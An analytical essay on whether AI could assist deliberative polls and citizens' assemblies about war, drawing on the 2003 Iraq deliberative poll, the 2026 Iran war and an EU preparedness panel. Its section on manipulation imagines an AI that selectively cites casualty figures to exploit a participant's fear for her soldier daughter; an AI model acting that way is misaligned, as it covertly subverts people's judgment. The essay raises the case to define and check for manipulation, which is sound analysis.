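# Using AI to support democratic deliberation about war without manipulating it

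## Deliberation about war, and the jobs AI could do in it

In public deliberation, people discuss the reasons and evidence for and against the options before they judge. Since the 1970s, researchers and governments have organised it through mini-publics, which are groups of citizens chosen by lot to resemble the population who study a public question and discuss it. Many have dealt with domestic matters such as energy, schools and local budgets, and a few with war and security. Language models can now do some of the work of running mini-publics. Whether that would improve public reasoning about war depends on which tasks the AI does and on what prevents the AI, the company that built it or the government that commissions the event from steering the result.

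### How a deliberative poll and a citizens' assembly work

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, proposed the deliberative poll in 1988. Organisers have since run more than 150 of them in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to Stanford's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* Researchers first question a random sample, as in any opinion survey. They then invite members of the sample to spend a weekend together and send them briefing materials that give the facts and the competing arguments. The organisers also publish the materials so that outsiders can judge their balance.

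At the event the participants split into small groups, each with a trained moderator, and work out questions to put to experts and politicians who disagree with one another. At the end everyone answers the original survey again. Fishkin and Luskin describe an extra questionnaire on arrival, which helps separate changes that came from reading at home from changes that came from the weekend itself. Samples typically start at around 200 people, and some are much larger. America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in the United States in 2019, had 526 participants.

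A citizens' assembly is usually smaller and takes longer. Organisers draw roughly 100 to 150 people by lot and adjust the draw so the group matches the population on traits such as age and region, and sometimes on opinion. Over several weekends, the members hear from experts, interest groups and campaigners, discuss the evidence with facilitators' help, and settle on recommendations by consensus or vote. The organisers then take the recommendations to a government or parliament. Smaller versions are called citizens' panels.

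An assembly has to produce a text, so its members face pressure to compromise. Participants in a deliberative poll don't face this pressure, because the poll reports percentages and doesn't require them to agree. Whoever drafts an assembly's text also has a kind of influence that no one has in a poll.

Either format can change opinion on security substantially. In a deliberative poll on unification with the North, held in South Korea in August 2011, the share of participants who agreed that South Korea should possess nuclear weapons fell from 53% to 34%. Support for continuing humanitarian aid to the North regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%. These are the organisers' own figures, and they measure the effect of the whole weekend without isolating its causes. (The organisers also report that agreement that unification is "unnecessary" rose to 91% while more people came to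 think it beneficial, which looks like a slip for "necessary".) Stanford University presents such shifts as the conclusions the public would reach if it had the chance to become informed. That interpretation depends on the quality of the briefing and moderation. If support for nuclear weapons can fall 19 points in a weekend, the people who write the briefing documents and run the groups have real power over the result.

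### Why war is a hard subject

The 2026 American attack on Iran is a useful case because public warning signs preceded a decision that was not made in public. President Trump directed a build-up of forces near Iran from late December 2025, and US and Israeli forces began strikes on 28 February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Conflict with Iran* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that members of both chambers of Congress had drafted resolutions to restrain the president long before the strikes, but that debate on them was due only in the week after the strikes.

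Secretary of State Marco Rubio briefed eight congressional leaders for an hour on Tuesday 24 February. He telephoned the eight again just before the attack and reached seven (Gringlas, 2026, *Iran strikes were launched without approval from Congress, deeply dividing lawmakers*). The armed services committees heard about the strikes after they had begun. Congress never voted to authorize them. The following Thursday, the House rejected a resolution to stop the operation, 212 to 219 (Fox News, *Trump reportedly says he must help pick Iran's next leader*). It was late June before both chambers voted to direct the president to end hostilities, the first time they had done so under the War Powers Resolution of 1973 (Zengerle, 2026, *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*). By contrast, George W. Bush spent months seeking authorization before the Iraq war (The Washington Times, 2026).

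So for about two months citizens could see that war was possible, and some politicians argued about it, but the government never put a plan before the public. Secrecy would have hampered a mini-public even if someone had convened one. Senator Chuck Schumer, one of the eight leaders entitled to the briefings, complained that the administration had not given Congress and the public critical details about the scope and immediacy of the threat. Briefing materials written that week would have lacked the same details. Ordinary citizens knew they lacked information. In a CNN poll taken as the strikes began, 39% said the US had not tried hard enough at diplomacy, 27% said it had, and a third were not sure.

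Opinion at the outbreak of a crisis can also be a poor starting point for deliberation, because support for leaders sometimes jumps, which political scientists call the rally-round-the-flag effect. *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (Ramsay and Gallagher, 2026) cites two familiar American cases. Jimmy Carter's approval rose 26 points after Iranians seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, and George W. Bush's rose 39 points, to 90%, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A mini-public that met in such a week would begin from views formed under shock, and members with doubts might not voice them.

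But the rally effect is much less regular than its fame suggests. In *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys*, Seo and Horiuchi (2022) examined 46 military disputes in 27 countries and found that, on average, these disputes lowered approval of national leaders. Even in the United States, relatively few wars and crises have set off a rally, according to the book *Rally 'round the Flag*. The Iran war did not set one off: the best early result for its supporters was an even split in a Fox News poll, and after the first week most polls put approval in the 30s. It seems right for organisers to measure any rally when participants arrive rather than assume there is one.

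Selection by lot cannot ensure that the people a war harms are represented. By mid-September 2026 the war had killed 18 American service members and wounded 824. In Iran it had killed 3,636 people by 7 April, 1,701 of them civilians. Both counts are from the Congressional Research Service, which also observes that, with American casualties relatively few, much domestic attention has gone to the resources the military has spent. A random sample of 200 American adults would contain a handful of serving soldiers at most, and nobody living in Iran. It would represent the electorate faithfully but exclude the population that suffered most of the deaths. Organisers can invite witnesses from abroad or set out their case in the briefing materials, but someone then has to choose who speaks for the people affected there.

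### Which decisions leave time for it

Some security decisions must be made within hours. A government that detects incoming missiles has no time to consult randomly selected citizens, and Fishkin does not recommend deliberative polls for crisis measures that must be decided instantly. Citizens can deliberate about the standing rules for these decisions, such as who may order retaliation and which responses need a parliament's consent, but they would have to do so in peacetime.

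Decisions to authorize force often leave weeks for deliberation. A deliberative poll meets for a weekend, but recruiting a sample and writing briefing materials that both sides accept takes longer. Organisers held one on Iraq shortly before the 2003 invasion. The build-up against Iran also left enough time for one, especially if Congress had kept a panel recruited and ready. The harder obstacle was that the panel would have had to debate a war the president had not formally proposed, using evidence the president controlled.

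American law creates a second opportunity for deliberation once fighting has begun. The War Powers Resolution requires a president to stop using force within 60 days, with a possible 30 more for a safe withdrawal, unless Congress authorizes it to continue. A mini-public could report to Congress before that deadline, when some early claims about the war could be checked against events. The deadline is less strict in practice, though. The Trump administration argued that a ceasefire had ended hostilities and that it therefore did not need to comply (The American Legion, 2026).

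Decisions about conscription, nuclear weapons, military aid and ceasefire terms usually allow months or years for deliberation, so they are the ones a mini-public could most plausibly inform. That time is least certain for ceasefire terms. The memorandum that the US and Iran signed on 17 June 2026 gave negotiators 60 days to settle sanctions, uranium enrichment and a $300 billion reconstruction plan. Those issues would suit an assembly, but the two countries were fighting again within weeks.

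A country may have time to deliberate about war and not use it. Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review recommended a "National Conversation" on defence, and the government accepted. In late May 2026 Sarah Ingham, who writes on the British military, complained in an opinion piece for ConservativeHome that the conversation had yet to begin. Ingham wants it to be a dialogue that includes some awkward questions, and also to spend part of its effort on "selling defence to a sceptical public". A government that commissions deliberation about war may well want both, and wanting to sell defence gives it a motive to tilt the dialogue.

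### The jobs AI could take

People already do all the work an AI might do in a mini-public, and they can slant it too. The table lists these jobs from least to most power over the outcome.

| Job | What the AI does | What it could tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | Carries speech and documents between languages | The tone of a remark and the charge of particular words |
| Moderator | Gives turns, keeps time, prompts quiet members, moves the agenda on | Who speaks, and which topics get a full hearing |
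| Summarizer | Condenses what many people said or wrote | Which views reach the other groups, the final report or the minister |
| Mediator | Drafts statements meant to win the agreement of people who disagree | The wording the group adopts as its own |
| Source of information | Answers factual questions or writes briefing materials | The premises from which everyone reasons |

This order is based on how much of the result passes through the AI and how easily participants would notice a slant. A translator handles every sentence, but usually one at a time, and a bilingual member can object. Some deliberations need translation, such as a 2009 deliberative poll across the European Union that ran in 21 languages. But a translator's choice of words can change the meaning of a remark about war. For example, the Arabic word *shahid* can be translated into English as "martyr" or as "person killed".

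An AI moderator controls how much people say without changing their words. Participants can see who is getting the floor, though they may not notice that the group spent forty minutes on the enemy's missiles and five on the refugees. A summarizer's work is harder for them to check, because each participant knows what their own group said but not what forty other groups said.

Either the mediator or the source of information could arguably go at the bottom of the table. In an assembly, the mediator may write the sentences that go to the government, but members can compare a draft with what they think and vote it down. They have nothing of their own to compare with an answer about a missile's range or a war's likely length. Most citizens can test a claim about schools or hospitals against some direct experience, but few have any experience of another state's nuclear programme. In a deliberative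 poll, the mediator has no final statement to write because the group adopts no text, yet the source of information matters just as much.

American polling on the Iran war roughly indicates how a few sentences of background might affect opinion. On 6–8 March Quinnipiac asked whether Trump should have received approval from Congress before taking military action, and 59% said yes. Over the same days, respondents to a poll sponsored by the Institute for Middle East Understanding were told about the war powers resolution then before Congress, including that it would require the removal of deployed troops, and 51% supported it. The two questions were about different things, so the added information can't explain the whole gap, but Ramsay and Gallagher suggest the mention of operational difficulties as one possible explanation. They also report that support was lower when polls used the word "war"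 than when they used "military action" or "strikes". That comparison is weaker, because the polls that used "war" came later, when support had already fallen. Still, an AI that answers questions about a conflict has to choose among these words.

If a single model writes the briefing, moderates the groups and summarizes the discussion, any bias it has can affect the result at all three stages, with no independent check between them.

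### What counts as manipulation

AI would inevitably influence people in all of these jobs, so the worry is more specifically about manipulation. Philosophers distinguish manipulation from coercion and rational persuasion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* discusses how it differs from other influences that are neither. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) define manipulation as hidden influence, "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they add that online manipulation works by targeting and exploiting a person's vulnerabilities as a decision-maker. On this account, manipulation requires both that the person does not see how the influence works and that it exploits a vulnerability.

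The philosopher Robert Noggle had earlier defined manipulation without requiring secrecy. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), he compares beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with proper settings. Belief should fit the evidence, for example, and fear should fit the danger. A manipulator tries to move other people's levers away from what the manipulator believes are the proper settings.

The accounts differ on open appeals to emotion. Suppose a defence ministry shows an assembly a film about children whom the enemy has killed, minutes before the final vote, and is open about its purpose. This is hard to classify as manipulation under the hidden-influence account. It is manipulation under Noggle's account if the ministry wanted the members to feel more fear than the danger deserves, but not if the officials sincerely thought that much fear was warranted. That is an awkward result for war,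 because officials often believe in the threat they are advertising.

A workable definition for mini-publics takes something from each: manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgment, often without the person noticing, instead of by giving reasons. The word "often" lets the definition cover the ministry's film. The definition leaves out intention because people dispute whether a language model intends anything, and participants are affected either way. It also makes no claim about lost autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that someone can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, and that any loss of autonomy has to be shown empirically. If that is right, members could say in an exit survey that they felt free to make up their own minds and still have been manipulated.

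A member of a citizens' panel on whether to bomb a neighbour's missile sites might ask the AI how many civilians would die. The AI could reply that published estimates run from 200 to 2,000, give reasons for trusting the lower ones, and state the best objection to those reasons. This is persuasion rather than manipulation, even if it moves the member towards bombing, because the member can inspect the argument and reject it. If the AI instead misread a table and gave 200 as the highest estimate, that would be an honest error. It might change the member's vote, but it would do so through the member's judgment, and a correction could undo it.

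Now suppose the member had already told the AI that her daughter is a soldier. The AI describes what one of those missiles did to a barracks, cites the estimate of 200 and leaves out the estimate of 2,000. Every sentence is true, but the answer plays on her fear for her daughter, and she can't see what the AI selected or why, so it is manipulation on the hidden-influence account. It is also manipulation on Noggle's account if whoever configured the AI wanted her to be more afraid than the evidence warrants.

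One transcript may not be enough to tell these cases apart, since a missing estimate looks the same whether the model dropped it by accident or on instruction. Many transcripts are more informative, because accidental errors should fall on both sides of the question. Errors that keep favouring the bombing point to either an instruction from the commissioner or an unintended slant from training. An unintended slant fits Noggle's account badly, because nobody was trying to mislead anyone, but it could sway a panel just as much. A check for manipulation therefore cannot replace a check for neutrality, meaning whether the AI applies the same standards to each side of the dispute.

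## The 2003 Deliberative Poll on Iraq

In January 2003, 343 randomly chosen Americans met in Philadelphia for a deliberative poll on foreign policy. They spent much of the weekend of 10–12 January arguing about a possible war with Iraq. Congress had authorized President George W. Bush to use force against Iraq the previous October, and UN weapons inspectors had returned there in November. The United States invaded in March 2003.

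### The briefing, the experts and the control group

Brady, Fishkin and Luskin ran the event with MacNeil/Lehrer Productions, the company that made the PBS NewsHour, and describe it in *Informed Public Opinion About Foreign Policy* (2003). Interviewers first questioned each person in the sample by telephone for 40 minutes. Those who then came to Philadelphia matched the adult population on age, education, race, military service and several other traits. They met in 24 small groups with moderators from the National Issues Forums, a nonpartisan network that holds local discussions of public questions.

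The Kettering Foundation, a research institute in Ohio, prepared the briefing book with the National Issues Forums. Former officials from both parties and a range of academics advised on it. According to PBS NewsHour's *The National Issues Convention* (2003), the book offered four approaches to America's role in the world: keeping the peace through military strength, promoting democracy, spreading free markets, and leading a partnership against shared global problems. This format helps people rank their priorities more than it helps them judge whether a particular government has a particular weapon.

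The experts represented the usual range of political views in Washington. They included Lawrence Korb, an assistant secretary of defense under Ronald Reagan; Peter Brookes of the conservative Heritage Foundation; William Niskanen of the libertarian Cato Institute; and Kevin Martin of the campaign group Peace Action. The Bush administration chose Richard Haass, the State Department's director of policy planning, as its spokesman for the final session, which many PBS stations carried live. The organisers chose Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's former national security adviser, as his counterpart. Judging by the affiliations Brady and colleagues list, none of the nine experts they name was a weapons inspector.

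The organisers also wanted a comparison with people who had not deliberated, because months had passed since the first interviews and opinion on Iraq kept changing, as The American Prospect's *Polling Center* explained. The pollster Steven Kull directed a telephone survey of 612 other adults, who answered many of the same questions once. The organisers' press release, carried by Science Blog as *Survey Shows Informed Americans See Iraq as a Threat* (2003), dates the end of that survey to 10 January, the day the convention opened, but *Considered Opinions on U.S. Foreign Policy* (Luskin, Fishkin and Iyengar, 2004) places it at the end of the weekend.

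### What the participants concluded

| View | Participants | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq is a threat | 87% | 74% |
| The US should shift its focus from Iraq to terrorism | 46% | 57% |
| Invade if the inspectors' evidence convinces both the US and the UN Security Council that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction | 77% | 73% |
| Invade if the evidence convinces the US but not the Security Council | 37% | 46% |
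| Invade if the inspectors find nothing new but the US still has reasons to believe Iraq has the weapons | 22% | 31% |

Participants were more worried about Iraq than the control group and less willing to invade on the American government's word alone. The 4-point difference on a UN-backed invasion is well within the margin of error for these comparisons, about 6.8 points, while the other differences exceed it. But according to the release on Science Blog, few of the differences between participants and non-participants were statistically significant, and the release did not list which ones were.

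The evidence is firmer for changes among the participants themselves. Over the weekend, support for unilateral American action against the spread of weapons of mass destruction fell from 58% to 44%, and support for unilateral action against terrorism fell from 67% to 52%. Support for working with the UN against the spread of such weapons rose from 85% to 92%. Participants did not become less willing to use American power in general. The full list of significant changes, in PBS NewsHour's *Shifts in Public Opinion During the Deliberative Poll* (2003), includes a rise from 55% to 69% in the share who thought the US should protect the world from countries likely to use these weapons. The list includes no question on Iraq itself, so the claim that deliberation changed minds about Iraq depends on the weaker comparison with the control group.

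Fishkin thought it remarkable that people could become both more concerned about Iraq and more committed to multilateral action. The two views seem coherent, because someone can believe in a danger and still want outsiders to check the evidence before a war, though the reporter for The American Prospect raised the possibility that the participants were merely muddled. In March 2003 the US government said it was convinced and the Security Council was not, as in the fourth row of the table. Only 37% of participants would have invaded in that situation. A government that followed the majority view would have kept the inspectors at work, even though 87% of participants saw Iraq as a threat.

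Most of the control group, who had not deliberated, would have given the same instruction, though. Only 46% of the group favoured invading without the UN's agreement. A December 2002 poll, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Americans Are of Two Minds About War in Iraq*, had already found that the public wanted hard evidence before supporting military action. If the 9-point difference is real, the weekend strengthened a caution that most Americans already had.

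### What they learned, and what nobody tested

Participants became better informed, with correct answers to nine knowledge questions rising by 12 percentage points on average. The share who knew that foreign aid takes up less than 1% of the federal budget rose from 19% to 64%, and support for increasing aid rose from 20% to 53%. The share who knew that the US has no veto in the World Trade Organization rose from 40% to 52%.

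None of those gains concerned Iraq. Luskin and colleagues list eleven foreign-policy knowledge questions and count only two as related to war, military security or multilateralism: the military's share of the federal budget, and whether the US has a veto on the Security Council. Brady and colleagues open their account with a clear example of the kind of ignorance that mattered, taken from a Knight-Ridder poll published on the day the convention ended. Only a sixth of respondents knew that none of the September 11 hijackers was Iraqi, and 44% thought that some or most of them were. Yet two-thirds believed they understood the arguments about the war well. A hijacker question in the Philadelphia survey would have directly tested whether deliberation corrects false beliefs about an enemy.

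Luskin and colleagues checked whether learning explained the changes in attitude. They related each participant's change on an issue to how much the person knew at the end and how far the person's starting view was from their small group's starting average. If information caused the changes, the people who ended up knowing most should have moved furthest in the direction that the whole sample moved. Seven of nine attitude measures changed significantly in Philadelphia, but knowledge significantly predicted the change in only one, foreign aid spending. It did not significantly predict the growing preference for acting with other countries.

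Participants may have learned relevant facts about Iraq that the survey did not cover, as Luskin and colleagues suspect. Or something else may have moved them, such as the tone of the discussion or the authority of the speakers. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Peer pressure seems to have had little effect. Opinions within the groups usually moved closer together, but when the researchers included a participant's own starting view and the group's average as separate predictors, the group average did not significantly predict change on any of the nine measures. Most of the group's apparent influence was the ordinary tendency of people who first give extreme answers to give milder ones the second time.

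### The online poll

Fishkin and the communication scholar Shanto Iyengar ran a parallel deliberative poll online, the first of its kind. It had 280 participants, and its 219 controls completed the questionnaire before and after the deliberation. (Stanford News Service's *First-ever online deliberative poll reveals informed opinions on worldwide issues* gives 303 controls.) The survey company Knowledge Networks drew both samples from its existing panels. The researchers gave computers to participants who lacked them, so the sample was not limited to people already online.

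Fifteen small groups met for eight one-hour sessions, two a week, with a break for Christmas. They used the same briefing materials as the Philadelphia groups and sent questions to experts, who posted answers on the NewsHour website. Participants talked by voice because the researchers feared that typing would put off the less literate. Software queued people who wanted to speak and showed who had the microphone, while human moderators led the discussion.

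Stanford announced that the results closely matched those from Philadelphia. On general attitudes, that is partly right. Four of the nine measures (foreign aid spending, fighting poverty, human rights and promoting democracy) moved significantly in the same direction in both polls, and none moved significantly in opposite directions. But the size of the change differed significantly on eight measures, and none of the nine measured opinion about Iraq.

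The measure closest to the Iraq dispute is multilateralism, scored from 0 to 1. The average rose from 0.733 to 0.786 in Philadelphia and from 0.735 to 0.748 online, though the online change could be due to chance. The two polls look more alike when each group of participants is compared with its own control group afterwards, with differences of 0.039 in Philadelphia and 0.032 online. This is some evidence that the two polls had similar results on working with other countries, but there is no evidence either way on whether they did on invading Iraq.

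Online participants also learned less, with knowledge scores rising by about 4 points, against 12 in Philadelphia. But knowledge predicted five of the six significant attitude changes online, a much better record than in Philadelphia. Luskin and colleagues had the impression that the Philadelphia discussions, held on the eve of the decision, were more partisan and focused heavily on the war, while the online ones were less emotional. If that impression is right, it is a reason to start deliberating before a crisis peaks. Online polls also suit fast-moving events because organisers can set them up much more quickly, and they cost a small fraction of what it takes to fly a national sample to one city.

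### A threat that inspectors did not confirm

*Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004) reviews what inspectors found in Iraq. On 7 March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported "no evidence or plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapons program". Hans Blix, the UN's chief weapons inspector, reported early that month that his teams had found no banned weapons apart from some short-range missiles. After the invasion David Kay, who had led the American search, said of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons: "I don't think they existed."

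Nobody in Philadelphia could have known this in January. Many experts thought it likely that Iraq had active chemical and biological programmes. Public suspicion also long predated the campaign for war. *A Secondary Analysis of U.S. Public Opinion Polls* (Becker, 2007) cites a November 1998 CBS poll in which 88% of adults said that Saddam Hussein would not keep his promise to give inspectors full access. The 87% of participants were not necessarily all mistaken either, since a person could regard Iraq as a threat without believing that it had stockpiles. Kay himself concluded that Saddam Hussein remained committed to acquiring nuclear weapons.

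Still, the weekend did not make participants more sceptical of the threat, and the recorded discussion suggests why. In a small group filmed for PBS NewsHour's *By the People*, a woman who had worked in medicine warned that Saddam Hussein could send one person with smallpox into the New York subway. A man replied that Iraq had no effective way of using such weapons against the US and that none of its neighbours wanted a war. Another participant, whose 14-year-old had asked on September 11 whether their city would be next, said that there comes a time to trust the government. These were reasonable things to say, but the group could not settle the disagreement about smallpox through discussion because no one at the table knew what weapons Iraq had.

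The final session did not offer much of a check either. Haass told participants that several governments were secretly producing weapons of mass destruction and that the US might sometimes have to strike first. In the exchange that PBS broadcast, Brzezinski objected to announcing pre-emption as a doctrine but did not dispute the claim about weapons. Haass was more candid about al-Qaeda than the administration's public case, and participants learned that the group had no proven direct link to Iraq because he chose to tell a questioner so.

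### Threat inflation, and a reply

Kaufmann examines why American democracy as a whole did no better. He counts any of four practices by officials as threat inflation: making claims beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible, assuming the worst about a series of unrelated facts, applying a lower standard of proof to alarming intelligence than to reassuring intelligence, or arguing in a circle. An example of circular argument is inferring Iraq's weapons from its hostile intentions and its intentions from its weapons. Kaufmann argues that the Bush administration did all four.

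He gives five reasons why it worked. One is that the administration changed the question. Before 2002 the debate was about whether the US could contain Iraqi aggression in the Middle East, and most experts thought it could. Officials then raised the possibility of a direct Iraqi attack on Americans. This gave people who had supported containment to protect the region a separate reason to favour war, which split the old majority without anyone having to win the argument about containment. The other reasons are the White House's control of intelligence, the president's authority on security matters, the weakness of the press and the opposition, and the shock of September 11.

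Government control of intelligence affects a mini-public most directly. Shortly before the congressional vote in October 2002, the administration released part of an intelligence estimate on Iraq but kept forty caveats and dissents secret. In one of them, the State Department's intelligence bureau concluded that aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were not meant for nuclear use, although officials were presenting the tubes as evidence of a nuclear programme. The dissents stayed classified until July 2003, so the briefing materials for the January poll could not have included them.

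Secrecy explains only part of the problem. Kaufmann himself argues that the information needed to refute nearly all the administration's claims was available both inside and outside the government. The British government's published dossier of September 2002, for example, said that Iraq could not produce a nuclear weapon while sanctions were effective. A briefing book with a chapter on the evidence for each claim could have quoted that sentence. The organisers could therefore have done somewhat better with public sources, but they would have needed people who knew the subject to find them.

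It also matters who was at fault. Kaufmann says the errors arose because top officials picked the assessments that suited them, not because the intelligence agencies made mistakes. But FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) describes a continuing dispute between critics who blame the agencies for exaggerating Iraq's capabilities and critics who blame White House pressure. If Kaufmann is right, letting a few trusted people read the secret caveats on the participants' behalf could have helped a great deal, but if the agencies were sincerely wrong, those readers would have repeated the mistake.

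In *Selling the Market Short?* (Krebs and Kaufmann, 2005), an exchange of letters with Kaufmann, the political scientist Ronald Krebs attributes the failure of opposition to the war mainly to September 11 and much less to the powers of the presidency. He argues that after a vivid attack, people overestimate the chance of another and ask what is possible instead of what is probable. Opponents of the war could show that an Iraqi strike was unlikely but not that it was impossible, so most Democrats who might have resisted kept quiet. Daniel Nexon, who quotes the letter at length in *Was effective opposition to the Iraq War impossible?* (Duck of Minerva, 2005), finds the central argument fairly persuasive but sees a danger of circularity, because Krebs infers from the opposition's failure that it had to fail. Nexon thinks better-organised opponents with other arguments might have done better.

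The Philadelphia poll is relevant to this disagreement but doesn't resolve it. The smallpox remark is the kind of reasoning that Krebs describes, and a weekend with experts on both sides left participants more worried than the control group. Contrary to Krebs, their fear did not lead them to support a war on the United States' word alone, and they became less willing for the country to act alone. Kaufmann could add that participants never saw the suppressed dissents, so the poll did not test the effect of full information.

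### Weak points in the design

Because the control group was surveyed only once, we can't tell how its members' views changed over the same period or whether they started out like the participants. There is some evidence that they did not. On a 0-to-1 measure of disagreement with the idea that America should just stay home, participants averaged 0.744 in their first interview and 0.848 after deliberating, while the control group averaged 0.682. More than a third of the final difference therefore existed before the weekend. Part of this may reflect the months between the two surveys, but people who agree to spend a weekend discussing foreign policy are probably already more outward-looking. The 13-point difference on the Iraqi threat could partly have a similar origin.

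Brady and colleagues report that participants also watched more television news, read more newspapers and talked more about public affairs once they knew they were going to Philadelphia. This is normally a benefit of deliberative polling, but in the winter of 2002–03 it also meant hearing more of the administration's case. Some of the added worry may therefore have come from the news rather than the event itself.

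Brady and colleagues acknowledge that briefing and experts can influence the outcome, and they call this a central issue. They say they drew on a wide range of opinion and opened all the materials and sessions to the media, which is a reasonable safeguard against a hidden slant. But even when a panel includes a balanced range of views, some may be presented less persuasively than others. The reporter for The American Prospect thought that speakers at both extremes "came off as conspiracy theorists and nuts", naming Martin of Peace Action and Brookes of Heritage, and noticed a dominant culture of the middle all weekend. Participants weighing the case against any war may have been judging Martin's performance as much as the case itself.

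The administration could also influence participants through its choice of spokesman. The same reporter found Haass far more moderate than the administration's hawks and guessed that Bush's strategists had sent him for that reason. Haass told participants that the US had not decided whether to act unilaterally. Kaufmann, relying on later memoirs and reporting, writes that top officials had been determined since early 2001 to change the regime in Iraq. Participants had no way to check what Haass said about his government's intentions, which mattered a great deal to them because their main condition for war was agreement at the UN.

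The poll had no visible effect on the decision. No official had promised to respond to it, and Congress had already voted. The few hundred participants had become warier of acting alone, but almost nobody else had heard their reasons. Brady and colleagues complain that their results drew far less media attention than the Knight-Ridder poll did. Outside the convention, opinion moved the other way. In the polls Kaufmann collects, the share of Americans who favoured invading even without the UN or allies rose from 45% in August 2002 to 55% in March 2003.

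### Foreign policy in America in One Room

Fishkin and colleagues fixed the control-group problem in their 2019 poll in Dallas. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that all but three of the 526 registered voters completed the final survey, and that a control group of 844 answered questions before and after the event. The briefing materials, which experts with opposing views vetted, were also more specific, giving arguments for and against each of 47 policy proposals.

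Foreign policy was one of five subjects. According to the executive summary of *America in One Room*, support for defending any NATO ally if attacked rose from 72% to 83%. Support rose from 51% to 67% for recommitting to the nuclear agreement with Iran, and from 47% to 74% for rejoining the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact. Most of the movement came from Republicans. The control group's views changed little, and its knowledge score rose by 1 point while the participants' rose by 14. This makes it much easier than in 2003 to attribute the changes to the event itself. It is less clear how long the changes lasted. PolicyEd (2022), a site with teaching material on the experiment, reports that participants moderated their attitudes in the short run and invites readers to discuss why they "ultimately went back to their old views".

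Both polls moved participating Americans towards alliances, agreements and foreign commitments. They may have come to favour these things because they learned more, or because experts influenced them. Foreign-policy experts tend to favour these things too, and in both years experts helped to write or vet the briefing materials and answered participants' questions. The organisers could have tested the influence of the materials by giving some randomly chosen small groups a briefing book by different authors. In 2003 they gave even the online groups the same materials.

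## European citizens' panels on crisis, war and foreign policy

Academics and a television company organised the 2003 poll on Iraq. In Europe, public authorities commission many mini-publics, so officials have at least agreed to receive the results. But the authorities also influence which questions are asked, and they have been much more willing to ask citizens how to cope with war and other crises than whether to fight.

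### The preparedness panel

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has run citizens' panels since 2022. According to The Brussels Times' *EU randomly recruits 150 citizens to shape crisis preparedness* (2026), the eighth was about readiness for emergencies. It brought together 150 people from all 27 member states for three weekends between 20 March and 24 May 2026. The European Commission's *Building a resilient Europe* gives the panel's two questions: how to empower all Europeans to be better prepared for crises, and how to ensure that the EU Preparedness Union Strategy is inclusive, effective and responsive to everyone's needs. The crises include climate disasters, pandemics and "geopolitical challenges", a term broad enough to include war.

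Both questions take for granted the strategy, which the Commission had adopted a year earlier. A member could have objected that emergency kits frighten people or that diplomacy would protect them better, but neither objection would have answered either question. nexus Institut's *European Citizens’ Panel on Crisis Preparedness* lists the Commission's communication department as the client. *Citizens' Panel on Preparedness*, from EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology-assessment bodies, describes the panel as "made in support of the new Commissioner", Hadja Lahbib.

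Recruiters knocked on doors in 150 randomly chosen places, according to *EU seeks citizens’ support for preparedness* (2026), by the German campaign group Mehr Demokratie. They then drew the panel from interested people, balancing gender, education, occupation, and town and country. Those criteria don't include attitudes to the EU or to defence, so the panel could have had too few sceptics without anyone noticing. Commission panels also reserve a third of their seats for people aged 16 to 25, according to the European Commission's *People-powered Politics*. This makes a panel less representative of the population, but there is a case for it on questions of war because armies mostly conscript young people.

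The members worked in 12 groups. They collected ideas in Brussels in March, began drafting recommendations online in April and finished in Brussels in May. The online weekend may have been a poor time to draft. An interpreter who had worked at these panels said that asking people to amend a document with others they cannot see "doesn't really work" (DemocracyNext's *Randomly selected people find common cause in 24 languages* (2026)). The Commission holds one of the three weekends online to save money, but each panel still costs it about €1.5 million.

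*European Citizens’ Panel on Preparedness Adopts 20 Recommendations for Crisis Readiness*, a report by the Bulgarian news agency BTA, describes the panel's 20 recommendations by theme. Members asked for common warning systems across the EU, critical-thinking education for all ages, and stricter oversight of online platforms. They also wanted more renewable energy and storage, priority for food produced in the EU, and local citizens' panels to help shape preparedness policy. None of the recommendations BTA describes is about weapons, conscription or sending troops.

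Several of the panel's recommendations are about coping alone for 72 hours. The panel wanted local organisations to bring 72-hour kits to vulnerable people, and it asked for common guidelines on what the kits contain and for brochures delivered door to door. The 72 hours were the Commission's idea, which Maarten Vergauwen, an official who had worked on the strategy, put to the panel in March, according to BTA's *Citizens Should Be Ready to Cope for 72 Hours in Crises* (2026). Members may have adopted it because they deferred to the official or simply because they found it sensible.

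### Where the panel may have used AI

Human interpreters translated what people said. Neither the Commission nor nexus, which ran the panel with three partner organisations, mentions AI in describing how the panel worked, so there is no good evidence that software took notes or grouped the members' ideas.

Machine translation of the written drafts is more likely, because the Commission had used it at the previous panel, on fairness between generations, in November 2025. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, sent an observer to that panel. Each group of participants typically worked on an English text, which software instantly translated into four other main languages, while interpreters translated aloud for speakers of the remaining languages. Machine translation is worse for less common languages, and an Estonian interpreter recalled a recent case in which "foot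 and mouth disease" came out as "football and infantry".

Under this arrangement, speakers of the largest languages can read a draft in their own language and object to a word, while everyone else has to catch that word through headphones or in the English text. This could create a bias on security questions, because Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all border Russia and all have small languages.

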